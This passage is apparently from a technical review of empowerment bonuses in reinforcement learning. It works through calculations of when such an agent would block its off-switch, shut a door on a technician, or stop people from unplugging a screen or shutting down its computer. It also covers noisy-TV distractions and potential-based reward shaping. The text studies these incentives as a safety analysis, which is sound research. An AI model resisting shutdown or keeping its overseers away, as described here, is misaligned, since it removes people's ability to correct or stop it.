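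Later off-switch tests have mostly varied things other than lookahead and discount factor, and a published test that varies these two separately is hard to find. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) derives how small an agent's reward for care must be, relative to its own reward, before it switches off the network supervising it, with γ set to 0.95. *ShutdownMod* (2026) compares how seven language models respond to six kinds of shutdown request. A test that varied lookahead and discount factor separately could check the shutdown calculation's prediction that, with the weight fixed at 0.01 and a penalty of 20 for blocking the off-switch, an agent with a lookahead of 1 and γ = 0.999 should block it, while an agent with a lookahead of 100 and γ = 0.99 should not.

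## How far a small weight limits the bonus

That prediction depends on the weight. At β = 0.0001, staying on would be worth only 0.23 to the agent that looks one step ahead, so a penalty of 1 would stop it from blocking the off-switch.

More generally, if empowerment never exceeds C bits, the bonus is at most βC at each step, and its discounted total, added up as before, is at most

B = βC/(1 − γ)

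B also limits how much task reward the agent will give up. Let T be a policy's expected total task reward and M its expected total bonus. The policy that is best for the combined reward must do at least as well on T + M as the policy that is best for the task alone:

T(combined) + M(combined) ≥ T(task) + M(task)

Moving the terms around gives

T(task) − T(combined) ≤ M(combined) − M(task) ≤ B

The last step holds because M is never below zero or above B.

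For an agent with an 8-bit sensor, C is 8. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, B is 0.01 × 8/(1 − 0.99) = 8. The bonus can make an agent give up almost 8 points of task reward. If the agent has 8 bits of empowerment everywhere except in a cell that locks behind it, and entering the cell gives a reward of 7.9, it gets a higher total by staying outside and collecting the bonus.

Whether 8 is small depends on the task. If the task gives 1 point per step, a perfect agent earns 100, and the bonus can reduce that by at most 8 per cent. If the task gives 1 point once, for reaching a goal that ends the episode, B is eight times the whole reward and guarantees nothing. Suppose an agent with 5.93 bits is standing next to such a goal. Waiting one more step earns it a bonus of 0.059 and lowers the value of the goal reward by only 0.01, because that reward comes a step later. So it waits, and the same calculation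 applies at every later step. It finishes the task only if β is below about 0.0017.

The bound depends only on differences in empowerment, so B is the width of the agent's empowerment range. B falls from 5.9 to about 2.5 if the agent runs indefinitely, cannot be switched off, and always has between 3.46 and 5.93 bits of empowerment. If the agent can be shut down, its empowerment can drop to 0 bits, and B returns to 5.9.

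Second, the bound assumes the agent has found the best policy for the combined reward. If its policy scores 2 points below the best, the agent may lose up to B + 2 points of task reward.

Third, C has to be finite. Belikov considers an agent whose next sensor reading is its action plus random noise, where both can take any value. If the actions have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.1, the reading carries about 3.3 bits about the action. With noise of 0.001 it carries about 10 bits, and with no noise it carries infinitely many. The agent can also raise the figure by making larger movements. Belikov proposes restricting the range of actions or adding noise. Designers who use a learned estimate can cap it.

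### Harm that costs no task reward

The bound limits only lost task reward, so it doesn't directly limit harm. If blacking out the million houses opens the robot's door without reducing its task reward, the bound does nothing to protect the houses.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that all the best policies for a task earn the same task reward by definition, but can earn different amounts of intrinsic reward. Any positive weight on the intrinsic reward then favors whichever of these policies earn the most of it, as in the critics' argument from ties.

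How much this matters depends on how often such ties occur. Discounting makes them rarer during a task, because any delay lowers the value of reaching the goal. If a goal worth 1 point is ten steps away and γ = 0.99, a one-step detour to close a door lowers the goal's discounted value by about 0.009 points. At β = 0.0001, an agent with about 6 bits of empowerment collects a total bonus of less than 0.007 points over the whole episode, so it won't make the detour. Ties are more likely when two routes are equally long, when a robot is waiting for its next job, or when it stays on after finishing. In Massari and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so their agents had no idle time afterwards.

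An agent without the bonus isn't necessarily safe in these situations. If it is indifferent between leaving a door open and closing it on a technician, it may do either, depending on chance details of its training. The bonus makes such an agent consistently prefer to close the door.

Designers can also break the tie against the harmful act by penalising it. If every policy that includes the act loses more than the bound, B, the best policy avoids it. With B = 8, a certain and immediate penalty of 20 is enough. But if supervisors detect the act only 30 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 6, and the bound no longer guarantees that the best policy avoids the act. The guarantee also fails if the penalty is certain but arrives 100 steps later, because discounting reduces it to about 7.3. Designers also have to think of the harmful act in advance.

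### Paying for changes in empowerment

A different way of giving the bonus removes the problem of ties, at least in theory. It comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning. In a lecture, Klassen (2016) gives an example of shaping going wrong: Randløv and Alstrøm's agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it received a reward for moving towards its goal but no matching penalty for moving away.

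Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With Φ = βEₙ, the agent gains when its empowerment rises and loses when its empowerment falls. Over three steps the discounted total is

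[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the agent runs forever, the first term on the right shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total, so the bonus can't change which policy is best or break a tie.

For example, an agent on the open floor with 5.93 bits of empowerment, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 has a potential of 0.059 while it is on and zero once it is off. If someone switches it off at once, the shaped bonus is −0.059. If it stays on, it receives 0.99 × 0.059 − 0.059, or about −0.0006, at every step, which also adds up to −0.059 after discounting.

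| When the agent goes off | Total of the plain bonus | Total of the shaped bonus |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | −0.059 |
| After 10 steps | 0.57 | −0.059 |
| After 100 steps | 3.8 | −0.059 |
| Never | 5.9 | −0.059 |

Unlike the shaped bonus, the plain bonus gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. The shaped bonus doesn't remove any reason to avoid shutdown that comes from the agent's task.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other kind of addition to the task reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best. This includes the plain bonus β·Eₙ(s′).

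The most important condition on the guarantee concerns the end of an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards for entering them are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above about 0.10. Shaping subtracts a state's potential only when the agent leaves that state, so the potential of a final state is never subtracted. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it stops because time has run out.

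Empowerment meets this condition automatically at shutdown but not at a goal. A robot that completes its delivery in an open hall has 5.93 bits of empowerment when the episode ends. Unless the designers set the potential to zero at the goal, the robot will prefer delivering to the hall over a cramped cupboard, even if the cupboard gives slightly more reward.

The bonus must also account for changes in the potential as the agent learns. Suppose an agent enters a room that its estimator rates at 6 bits, and the estimate then falls to 4. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 0.06 on entering and loses only 0.04 on leaving, so it keeps 0.02 for having visited a room that the estimator overrated. The remedy is to subtract the old estimate for the state the agent is leaving and add the new estimate for the state it enters. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko used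 this method in 2012 to extend the guarantee to potentials that vary with time.

Many agents store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so one batch may mix bonuses computed from old and new estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when the guarantees still hold with stored experience, learned value estimates and automatic rescaling of rewards. It is not yet known how fast a shaping reward can change without destabilising the learner.

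### Shaping with intrinsic rewards

Potential-based shaping was designed for simple functions of the state, but many intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's whole history and on networks that are still learning. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proposed PBIM, a method that gives the agent intrinsic rewards during an episode and subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. In two small worlds, one with a key and a door and one with a cliff, PBIM kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalised the method so that it can also subtract each reward after a fixed delay.

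PBIM relies on the episode ending to cancel the bonuses, which is a weakness if the agent might resist shutdown. If the agent can postpone the end forever, the deduction never comes and the agent keeps the bonuses. The deductions can also become very large. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.06 given 1,000 steps earlier requires a deduction of about 1,400.

That may be one reason these methods do badly in long episodes. Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested both in *Montezuma's Revenge*, along with a third method that steadily reduces the bonus to zero. None did better than an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus and no guarantee.

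Their own method, ADOPS, adjusts the reward only where the intrinsic reward would change which actions are best. It uses the agent's estimates of future task reward and future intrinsic reward for each action. Suppose letting a technician in and shutting the door are equally good for a robot's task, but shutting the door leads to 5.9 more in future bonuses. In its ideal form, ADOPS adds 5.9 to the reward for letting the technician in, which restores the tie. If shutting the door also loses the robot 1 point of task reward, ADOPS instead takes slightly more than 4.9 off the bonus for shutting it, so that letting the technician in remains better.

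ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and it outperformed the ordinary novelty bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It is promising for empowerment, though that experiment used a novelty bonus. The guarantee also assumes correct values, but a real agent has only estimates of them. A robot that has rarely seen a technician may misjudge the consequences of letting one in, and a correction based on that estimate could leave it preferring to shut the door.

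Guarantees that a bonus will leave the best policy unchanged have failed before. Forbes and colleagues mention an earlier method for converting any reward into a potential-based one, which later researchers showed could change the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping rewards that can also change the best policy.

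### Reward and empowerment in one equation

By contrast, *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) lets empowerment change the best policy. A Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, under the best action. The paper adds empowerment to the immediate reward, weighting the task reward by α and empowerment by β.

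With α = 1 and β = 0, the equation describes an ordinary reward-maximiser. With α = 0 and β = 1, it describes an agent that maximises the discounted sum of its one-step empowerment. In between, only the ratio of the two weights affects the agent's choices. They also proved that no state's value can exceed

(α·max|R| + β·log|A|)/(1 − γ)

where max|R| is the largest task reward and |A| the number of actions. The part containing β is B, with C set to the most that one action can convey.

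In one version of their method, the agent has to vary its actions to make them informative as it goes. Suppose two actions lead to different but equally promising states, and one earns 1 point more reward. The odds that the agent takes the higher-reward action are e^(α/β) to 1. At α = β = 1, it takes the worse action about 27 per cent of the time, while at β = 0.1 it does so about once in 22,000 choices. A second version first learns how much empowerment each state offers, then adds that to the task reward like an ordinary bonus.

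Their grid-world calculations confirm that an agent can plan over a long horizon using a bonus with a short lookahead. Even with a lookahead of one step, the summed bonuses were high in open areas, from which the agent could reach many cells, and low in corners and dead ends. In one grid, reaching the goal ended the episode, so without the task reward the goal had a low value, as dead ends did.

Leibfried and colleagues then tested both versions on simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. Both learned faster at first on three pendulum tasks, and each helped on some harder tasks, such as making a four-legged or humanoid robot walk. Neither consistently beat a strong standard method. This didn't surprise the researchers, because a task may give high rewards in states with low empowerment, and the two rewards then partly conflict.

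### Weights and lookaheads in published systems

Published systems differ widely in what counts as "small" and "short".

| System | Lookahead | Weight on empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Massari and colleagues, first two worlds | 1 step | 0.0001 |
| Massari and colleagues, third world | 1 step | 0.0000125 |
| Leibfried and colleagues, simulated robots | 1 step | 0.1, with the task reward multiplied by 10 |
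| Yuan and colleagues, box-pushing robot | 1 step | Rises with influence over the box |
| Garg and colleagues | Random, 99 steps on average | Best of three, reduced to zero during training |
| Mohamed and Rezende | 5 steps | No task reward |
| Salge and colleagues, block world | 15 steps | No task reward |
| Tiomkin and colleagues, pendulum | Half a second | No task reward |

The longer fixed lookaheads come from agents that had no task. Massari and colleagues' systems and the simulated robots are closest to the modest bonus that defenders describe, but even their weights differ greatly. Dividing Leibfried and colleagues' weights by 10 gives 0.01 per point of the original task reward, which is 100 times Massari and colleagues' larger weight.

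In the second version of their method, Leibfried and colleagues limited the empowerment estimate to between −20 and 20 at each step and used γ = 0.99. The bonus could therefore reduce the original task reward by up to 0.01 × 40/0.01 = 40 points, which would be 40 per cent of the maximum total for a task that gives 1 point per step. For Massari and colleagues' first two worlds, an average bonus of 3 units per step and the same γ would make B equal to 0.03, or 3 per cent of the reward for reaching the goal. Their estimate had no fixed cap, so this figure is an illustration, not a guaranteed limit.

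Even a weight that small doesn't keep the bonus's influence small throughout training. Until an agent first reaches the goal in one of these worlds, the bonus is its only reward, so what it learns before then comes from the bonus, whether β is 0.0001 or 1.

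## Noisy televisions and screens the agent can control

When the bonus is an agent's only reward, the agent can settle wherever the bonus is easiest to collect, even if it learns nothing there. The best-known case is the noisy-TV problem, in which an exploring agent stops in front of a television and keeps watching because it can never predict the next picture.

The noisy-television problem arises when an agent is rewarded for curiosity, measured by how badly its model predicts the result of each action. This reward works well in an ordinary maze. An unfamiliar room produces large errors, the errors shrink as the model learns the room, and the agent moves on. A television showing random pictures keeps producing errors, so the agent has no reason to leave. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) cite 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber as an early source on the problem, which they describe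 as still open.

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in 2018 in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It never found the goal in their trials without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

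Better prediction doesn't solve the problem. Even with a perfect model, the average surprise equals the entropy of the next outcome, so the agent seeks out the most random outcomes it can find. Burda and colleagues add that a model too simple to predict the outcomes, or a sensor that misses part of the scene, has the same effect even when the outcomes aren't truly random. They hadn't noticed the problem in their video game experiments, so they built an environment to demonstrate it.

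### Three screens with 256 images

Exact empowerment resists pure noise, because noise adds the same amount to both terms of H(S′|s) − H(S′|A, s).

Suppose an agent senses nothing but a screen with 256 possible images. Complete uncertainty about the image is then log₂256 = 8 bits.

A random screen changes at every step, whatever the agent does. There are 8 bits of uncertainty about what it will show next, and knowing the agent's action doesn't reduce them, so empowerment is 8 − 8 = 0 bits.

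A shuffle screen has a button that calls up one of 256 images at random. If the agent doesn't press it, the image stays the same. Someone who knows whether the agent pressed has 8 bits of uncertainty about the resulting image if it did and none if it didn't, which averages 4 bits when the agent presses half the time. Someone who doesn't know whether it pressed has 4.98 bits of uncertainty. The difference is 0.98 bits, and pressing more or less often would not noticeably increase it. It is slightly below 1 bit because one press in 256 calls up the image that was already showing.

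A menu screen lets the agent choose any of 256 images. Knowing the agent's choice removes all uncertainty about the image, so empowerment is 8 − 0 = 8 bits. With five keys, the agent needs four presses to reach 8 bits, because three can select at most 125 images, which gives only 6.97 bits.

| Screen | H(S′\|s) | H(S′\|A, s) | Empowerment (bits) | Average surprise with a perfect model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
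| Random | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Shuffle | 4.98 | 4 | 0.98 | 8 for each press |
| Menu | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Curiosity and empowerment rank the random and menu screens in opposite order. A curious agent finds the random screen highly rewarding, while an agent that maximises empowerment gets nothing from it. The menu screen stops rewarding the curious agent once it has learned the controls, but it gives the empowerment-maximising agent as many bits of empowerment as the sensor allows at every step, for as long as the screen works.

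The television in the maze was a shuffle screen. A curious agent would earn reward by repeatedly pressing the screen's button. An empowerment bonus would instead reward an agent for being able to press it, so that agent may stay near the button without touching it. A longer lookahead would not increase the bonus from the screen, because the image is just as random after ten presses as after one.

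Noise can drive away an agent with an exact empowerment bonus. If static replaces the agent's view of the open floor half the time, its five-step empowerment falls from 5.93 bits to 2.97, because its choices have no visible result during the static. The bonus therefore helps the agent avoid the trap of a noisy television, but it creates another trap, a display that the agent controls.

### How noise can mislead an estimate

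These figures assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that it tries each of two actions ten times on the random screen. It sees 20 images, nearly all different, so almost every image seems to follow only one of the actions. A simple tally of the results would put the empowerment at close to 1 bit, when the true value is zero. After 10,000 trials, the same method would be off by only about 0.02 bits. But with five actions and a lookahead of five, there are 3,125 action sequences to tell apart, and an agent in a large world may try each one rarely or never.

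A neural network that guesses the agent's actions can make the same mistake by memorising which action came before each picture. Mohamed and Rezende's lower bound holds on average over fresh outcomes, so engineers have to check the network's guesses on experience it didn't train on. Massari and colleagues' estimator compares the errors of two predictors, and it can fail when one has trained slightly worse than the other. In front of a random screen, both errors are large and should cancel. If both should be 8 but one is 5 per cent too high, the remaining 0.4 looks like control.

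Noise can also lower the estimates by making the actions hard to guess, so the agent may leave a place where it could have done a lot.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a version of curiosity that also depends on guessing actions. Burda and colleagues trained a network to infer the agent's action from the readings before and after it, then measured surprise only in the features that this network had learned. Those features should exclude static unrelated to the agent's actions. Yet the television slowed these agents too, probably because the picture changed when the agent pressed the button, so encoding the change helped the network identify the press. An empowerment estimate could have the same problem. It should include whether the agent pressed the button, which is worth about 1 bit, but it might also count the particular image as the agent's choice.

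### The alarm and the display

A controllable display can prevent exploration even when the agent's calculations are perfect, as the alarm world of Viteri and colleagues shows. In this world, the agent must choose between inspecting a machine and keeping the machine's display on. There is a 50% chance that the alarm will ever ring. After the agent chooses, readings from the display alternate with readings from the alarm. In play mode, each display reading has a digit, which the agent sets to 0 or 1 with its buttons, and a colour, which the machine picks at random from two equally likely options.

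The colour works like a noisy television, and the digit like a menu screen. If the agent chooses each of the two digits equally often, H(S′|s) is 2 bits and H(S′|A, s) is 1 bit, so empowerment is 1 bit, all from the digit. A reward for surprise is also 1 bit per display reading, all from the colour. Viteri and colleagues prove that both rewards lead the agent to keep the display on and skip the inspection, although they come from different halves of the display.

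The proof for empowerment is short. Let s be the probability that the agent inspects. If it plays, its lookahead ends alternately on a display reading, worth 1 bit, and on an alarm reading, worth nothing, so playing averages half a bit per step. Inspecting averages zero. The long-run average is therefore

s × 0 + (1 − s) × ½ = (1 − s)/2 bits

An agent that always inspects gets 0 bits per step, one that decides by tossing a coin gets 0.25, and one that never inspects (s = 0) gets 0.5. Only s = 0 achieves the maximum. Changing the lookahead changes which steps have the 1 bit, but half of them still do, so the result is the same for a lookahead of 1 or 1,000.

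Viteri and colleagues use an average because the undiscounted total grows without limit for any agent that sometimes plays, so an agent that inspects 99 times out of 100 would tie with one that never inspects. Discounting also breaks the tie in favour of playing. At γ = 0.99, playing is worth about 50 bits more than inspecting, or half a point of reward with a weight of 0.01. If a task gave the agent more than half a point for learning whether the alarm would ring, the best policy for the combined reward would be to inspect.

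An agent that plays learns less than one that inspects, because the inspecting agent can reproduce the playing agent's records but the playing agent can't reproduce the inspecting agent's. An agent that inspects has the answer about the alarm and every later alarm reading. It also knows the rule behind the display, so it can produce realistic display readings by tossing its own coins. An agent that plays can't reconstruct the answer about the alarm, because an alarm that has been silent for a million steps may ring on the next step or never ring. If its method must work for every possible delay, it can do no better than guess, with an error of one half.

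A reward for information gain does better here if future rewards are discounted. At the start, the agent lacks 2 bits of information about whether and when the alarm will ring, and inspecting provides 1 of them immediately. Discounting makes early information worth more, so the agent inspects. Without it, every policy eventually collects the same 2 bits on average, so inspecting and playing earn the same expected reward.

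The empowerment result applies to exactly optimal policies, not to learning agents. It also depends on the choice being permanent. If the agent could inspect and then switch the display back on a few steps later, it would lose only a bit or two of bonus by inspecting. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, and according to its own statement, AI systems contributed to the proofs and the writing. This is a smaller concern for the empowerment argument because it is fairly easy to check by hand.

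### Rewards that fade as the agent learns

Hou and colleagues reward improvement in the agent's model, which they call learning progress monitoring:

reward = average log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If training halves the error, the reward is ln 2, about 0.69. On a random screen the error stays the same, so the average reward is zero. A second network estimates the average error of the previous model, because comparing against a single earlier version could give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. The proof that the reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing assumes one simple, constant kind of noise, so the case for the method in more complex environments depends on experiments.

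One test used pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that subtracts the agent's estimate of the noise. Its reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, and for part of that time it was higher for the random transitions than for the predictable ones.

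Hou and colleagues also tested their learning-progress agent in a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit. It covered 1,434 of them when the middle room had a wall of static, and 1,340 when choosing to do nothing replaced its view with a random photograph. Both were the best results in their condition. Without noise, a method based on the distance between states did best, covering 1,276. The reported averages imply that the learning-progress agent covered about 1,269 without noise, fewer than in either noisy condition. Static is unlikely to have helped it, so the differences between conditions are probably due partly to chance.

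In another test, an agent drove a car back and forth in a valley. The agent could also use an extra control that froze the car and replaced the sensor reading with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds some of the methods covered.

| Reward | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
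| Distance from earlier states | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Surprise, in features learned by guessing actions | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress lost 12.4 per cent of its coverage, while the six rival methods lost between 33 and 86 per cent. Its lead over the disagreement method is uncertain, since there were only five runs and its results varied widely between them. However, four of the rivals did better than learning progress when there was no noise. The sharp fall in the last row is another reason to be cautious about estimates that depend on guessing actions, because the agent triggered this noise itself.

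*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) rewards disagreement among five predictors. When the next picture is random, all five learn to predict the same average picture, so they stop disagreeing and the reward fades. The method, conditional information gain, also withholds reward for uncertainty that the agent has already examined in the same imagined 15-step sequence.

The distractors were shuffle screens, where the agent controlled when the colours changed but not which colours appeared. In two grid worlds, the colours of the visible floor changed at random whenever the agent used its "drop" action, which had no other use in the task. In a third, the same action recoloured an orb. With these distractors, five of the six rival methods almost never succeeded in any of the three worlds. The sixth, which rewards disagreement as conditional information gain does, did worse than conditional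 information gain in all three. But in one of these worlds without the distractor, a rival that rewards variety of experience succeeded about twice as often as conditional information gain. In a button puzzle with a distractor, one of the methods that had failed in the grid worlds did best, and the researchers say they have no clear explanation.

An empowerment bonus might have worked fairly well with the floor colours. Being able to recolour the floor would add at most about 1 bit of empowerment, and roughly the same amount almost everywhere, because the agent sees the coloured floor wherever it looks. The bonus would therefore give the agent little reason to stay in any particular place. This is a prediction from the definition of empowerment, because none of these comparisons included an empowerment bonus.

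Some agents explore without any added bonus. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has a single goal and receives no reward. The agent heads for states whose learned representations resemble the goal's. At first nearly every state's representation does, but training reduces the resemblance for states the agent visits without reaching the goal. When the researchers gave the agent an imaginary goal in a four-room maze, it ruled out one room after another and finally wandered at random.

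By this account, a room with a noisy television should lose its appeal like any other room that doesn't lead to the goal, however unpredictable the pictures are. That depends on the network recognising the room as the same place when the picture changes. If it treated each picture as a new place, the agent would have to rule out all 256 separately. A screen that showed a picture of the goal might also attract such an agent. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of floor the same representation as the goal, the agent often made a detour to it, even in runs where it went on to reach the real goal.

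Rewards for learning solve the problem of both the menu screen and the random one, because an agent that knows how the screens work has nothing left to learn from either. But they do so by rewarding learning instead of control. If designers add a learning reward to an empowerment bonus, the learning reward fades and the menu screen still gives 8 bits of empowerment.

### When a screen is worth protecting

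An agent absorbed by a screen seems at first to be a nuisance rather than a danger, because it isn't gathering resources or influencing anyone. It also fails at its job. At β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the menu screen is worth 8 points, so the agent would never finish a task that is worth 1 point and ends the episode. Its designers would see a task score of zero and fix the bonus before anyone used the machine.

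A smaller weight makes the problem less visible. At β = 0.0001, the screen is worth only 0.08 points, so the agent leaves it to do the task. If the episode continues afterwards, the agent goes back to the screen, but the task score no longer reflects this.

The agent then has a reason to protect the screen. Suppose a person shares it and, half the time, switches to a random image after the agent has chosen one but before the agent looks. If the agent can't tell when this has happened, its empowerment falls from 8 bits to 3.02. Keeping the person away therefore raises its empowerment by 4.98 bits, about three times as much as in the earlier example of an object with four positions, even though nothing depends on which picture is showing. The agent would also have a reason to stop someone from unplugging the screen, and more to gain from doing so, since a blank screen gives 0 bits. This is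 in addition to its incentive to stay switched on itself.

A curious agent would also have a reward to protect, because the random screen gives it 8 bits of surprise per step until someone turns the screen off. The safety risk depends on whether the reward runs out. Rewards for curiosity and empowerment can continue indefinitely, but a reward for learning progress stops once the agent has learned how a screen works, so the agent then loses nothing if someone unplugs the screen.

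The simplest remedy is to leave the screen out of the reading used to compute the bonus, as Yuan and colleagues did when they counted only their robot's influence over a box. This is harder for software agents, which sense the world mostly through displays they can change. Suppose an agent has 27 keys, for the letters and the space bar, and a blank document it can read. Five key presses can produce over 14 million different texts, so its empowerment is 23.8 bits. That is the maximum for any agent with 27 actions and a lookahead of five. An agent would also reach it if someone wrote down its every action, as in Amodei and colleagues' example.

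A defender of the bonus can cite this in its favor. When the agent has the document in front of it, all its possible sequences of actions already lead to different readings, so it can't gain a single bit by taking control of a bank account or a power station. A harmless document would therefore give the agent the maximum bonus. Designers could even provide one on purpose, though the bonus would then give the agent no reason to explore anything else.

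With the document, the agent has no reason to acquire more, but it still has a reason to keep what it has. People can read the document without affecting the agent's empowerment, but they reduce that empowerment if they type in the document unpredictably, close it or shut down the computer. An agent with a long planning horizon and a world model that included those people would have a reason to stop them from doing so, and that reason would be just as strong if the document contained only random letters.

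## What changes as horizons, world models and capabilities grow

An agent protecting a document can act against people only if it can foresee what they will do and has a way to stop them. The small agents in most published experiments could do neither. A more capable agent could do both while receiving the same bonus, β·Eₙ(s′), because the formula doesn't specify how long an action lasts, how far the sensors reach or how well the agent predicts.

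### Longer actions

The lookahead is measured in actions, not time steps. If each action is a learned skill lasting 1,000 steps, such as going to the loading bay, a lookahead of five covers 5,000 steps. On the open grid, that would put about 50 million cells within range instead of 61, and with enough skills to choose from, empowerment could rise from 5.93 bits to 25.6. The new kinds of event within range matter more than the extra bits. Spending money or opening a safe may each take a single action, so the bonus can reward an agent for having the money or knowing the code.

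Longer actions can also lengthen the planning horizon. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99 per step, preventing a technician's visit 1,000 steps away was worth only 0.0003 to the robot. If each decision covers 1,000 steps, the same visit is one decision away. If designers keep γ at 0.99 but apply the discount and the bonus once per decision, preventing the visit is worth about 5.9, even if the robot's empowerment hasn't changed.

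*Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes a way to build long skills in layers. Each skill is a command to reach a point relative to the agent's current position. The agent practises reaching points in and around a box, then resizes or moves the box to cover the points it can reach reliably. A larger box contains more distinguishable skills, so enlarging it raises the estimate of empowerment. The next layer uses the points in that box as its actions and learns a larger box.

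The researchers tested this on the simulated ant and a simulated runner that moves along a line. The table shows the ant's tasks in open fields.

| Field | Skill layers | Maximum actions in each layer | Basic actions in the longest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 by 40 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 by 200 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 by 200 | 2 | 20, 10 | 200 |
| 800 by 800 | 2 | 50, 40 | 2,000 |
| 800 by 800 | 3 | 20, 10, 10 | 2,000 |

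After learning these skills without a task, the agent learned to use them to reach goals anywhere in the field. In the largest field, it could use up to ten of its longest skills in a row, for a total of up to 20,000 basic actions, and the furthest goals took over 13 minutes of movement. Three layers worked better than two in that field, even though the longest skills had the same maximum length in both versions, so the layering itself made long skills easier to learn. Of two earlier methods, one had covered only a 4 by 4 area and the other only part of a 30 by 30 area.

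The researchers also found that, because empowerment grew only logarithmically with the size of the box, the agent had little incentive to keep enlarging a box that was already large. They therefore had the network output the logarithm of the box's dimensions, so that equal changes in output multiplied those dimensions by equal factors and earned equal rewards. Empowerment still grew logarithmically with the box's size, but this no longer hindered learning.

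The method needs a model that can simulate the result of each skill, and its boxes can't represent a maze. It also uses empowerment only to learn skills. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) distinguishes this use from rewarding an agent for moving to states where it has more skills, which is what an empowerment bonus does. The ant experiment shows that a measure with a short lookahead at each layer can cover thousands of steps, but it doesn't show that a bonus would make the ant seek power.

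### Wider sensors and better predictions

A software agent's "local" sensor reading may describe something far away. The robot in the control room got 0 bits of empowerment from the button that cut power to a million houses, because pressing it changed nothing in the room. If an agent with the same button can also read a web page that shows whether the houses have power, the button can give it 1 bit. Restricting the agent to the text on its screen doesn't prevent this, because that text can show the state of any system its tools can reach.

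If each of an agent's actions is to write a 100-character message using 26 letters and a space, and the agent can read the message back, its empowerment is about 475 bits in every situation. Because the bonus would then be the same everywhere, designers would have a practical reason to exclude the agent's own text from the observations used to calculate empowerment. But this would remove a harmless way for the agent to earn the maximum bonus, and much of what remained in the observations would be the state of outside systems.

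Better prediction can increase empowerment without any change in the world. Suppose a switch turns a lamp on or off, but a hidden relay sometimes reverses the effect. An agent that can get the result it chose only 60 per cent of the time has 0.03 bits of control over the lamp. If it learns to tell from a click when the relay will reverse the switch and gets the result it chose 99 per cent of the time, it has 0.92 bits. An agent with a poor world model may leave a switch alone because it doesn't know how to use it. Likewise, an agent that doesn't know that a locked door keeps the technician out has no reason to lock it.

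A better world model doesn't always make conflict more likely. It also corrects an agent that mistook noise for control, or that wrongly believed it could keep the technician out. In Salge and Polani's simulation, predicting a person's movements let a robot stay closer to them. But prediction alone doesn't give an agent control over a lever that a supervisor always resets, and a better model makes the agent more likely to find a way to keep the supervisor away.

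At present, the cost of measuring empowerment is a practical limit. Levy and colleagues explain that finding the most varied set of skills means comparing many slightly different sets, and trying each one many times from many states. Researchers therefore usually assumed that the agent had a simulator. Levy and colleagues replaced the simulator with a model that predicts only a compact summary of the final state. Their score for a set of skills is

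J = I(Z; Zₙ) − D

where Z is the skill and Zₙ the predicted summary. The first term is higher when the skills use more distinct sequences of actions. D is the average mismatch between the summary predicted from the actions and the one computed from the state they led to, and it penalises different sequences that end in the same state.

In tests that included images and random outcomes, this method found about as many skills as the leading method did with a simulator. Levy and colleagues still say empowerment is not yet a scalable way to train general-purpose agents. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that most empowerment methods rely on explicit models of the environment. As the methods improve, designers may lengthen the lookahead.

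### One bit for each switch

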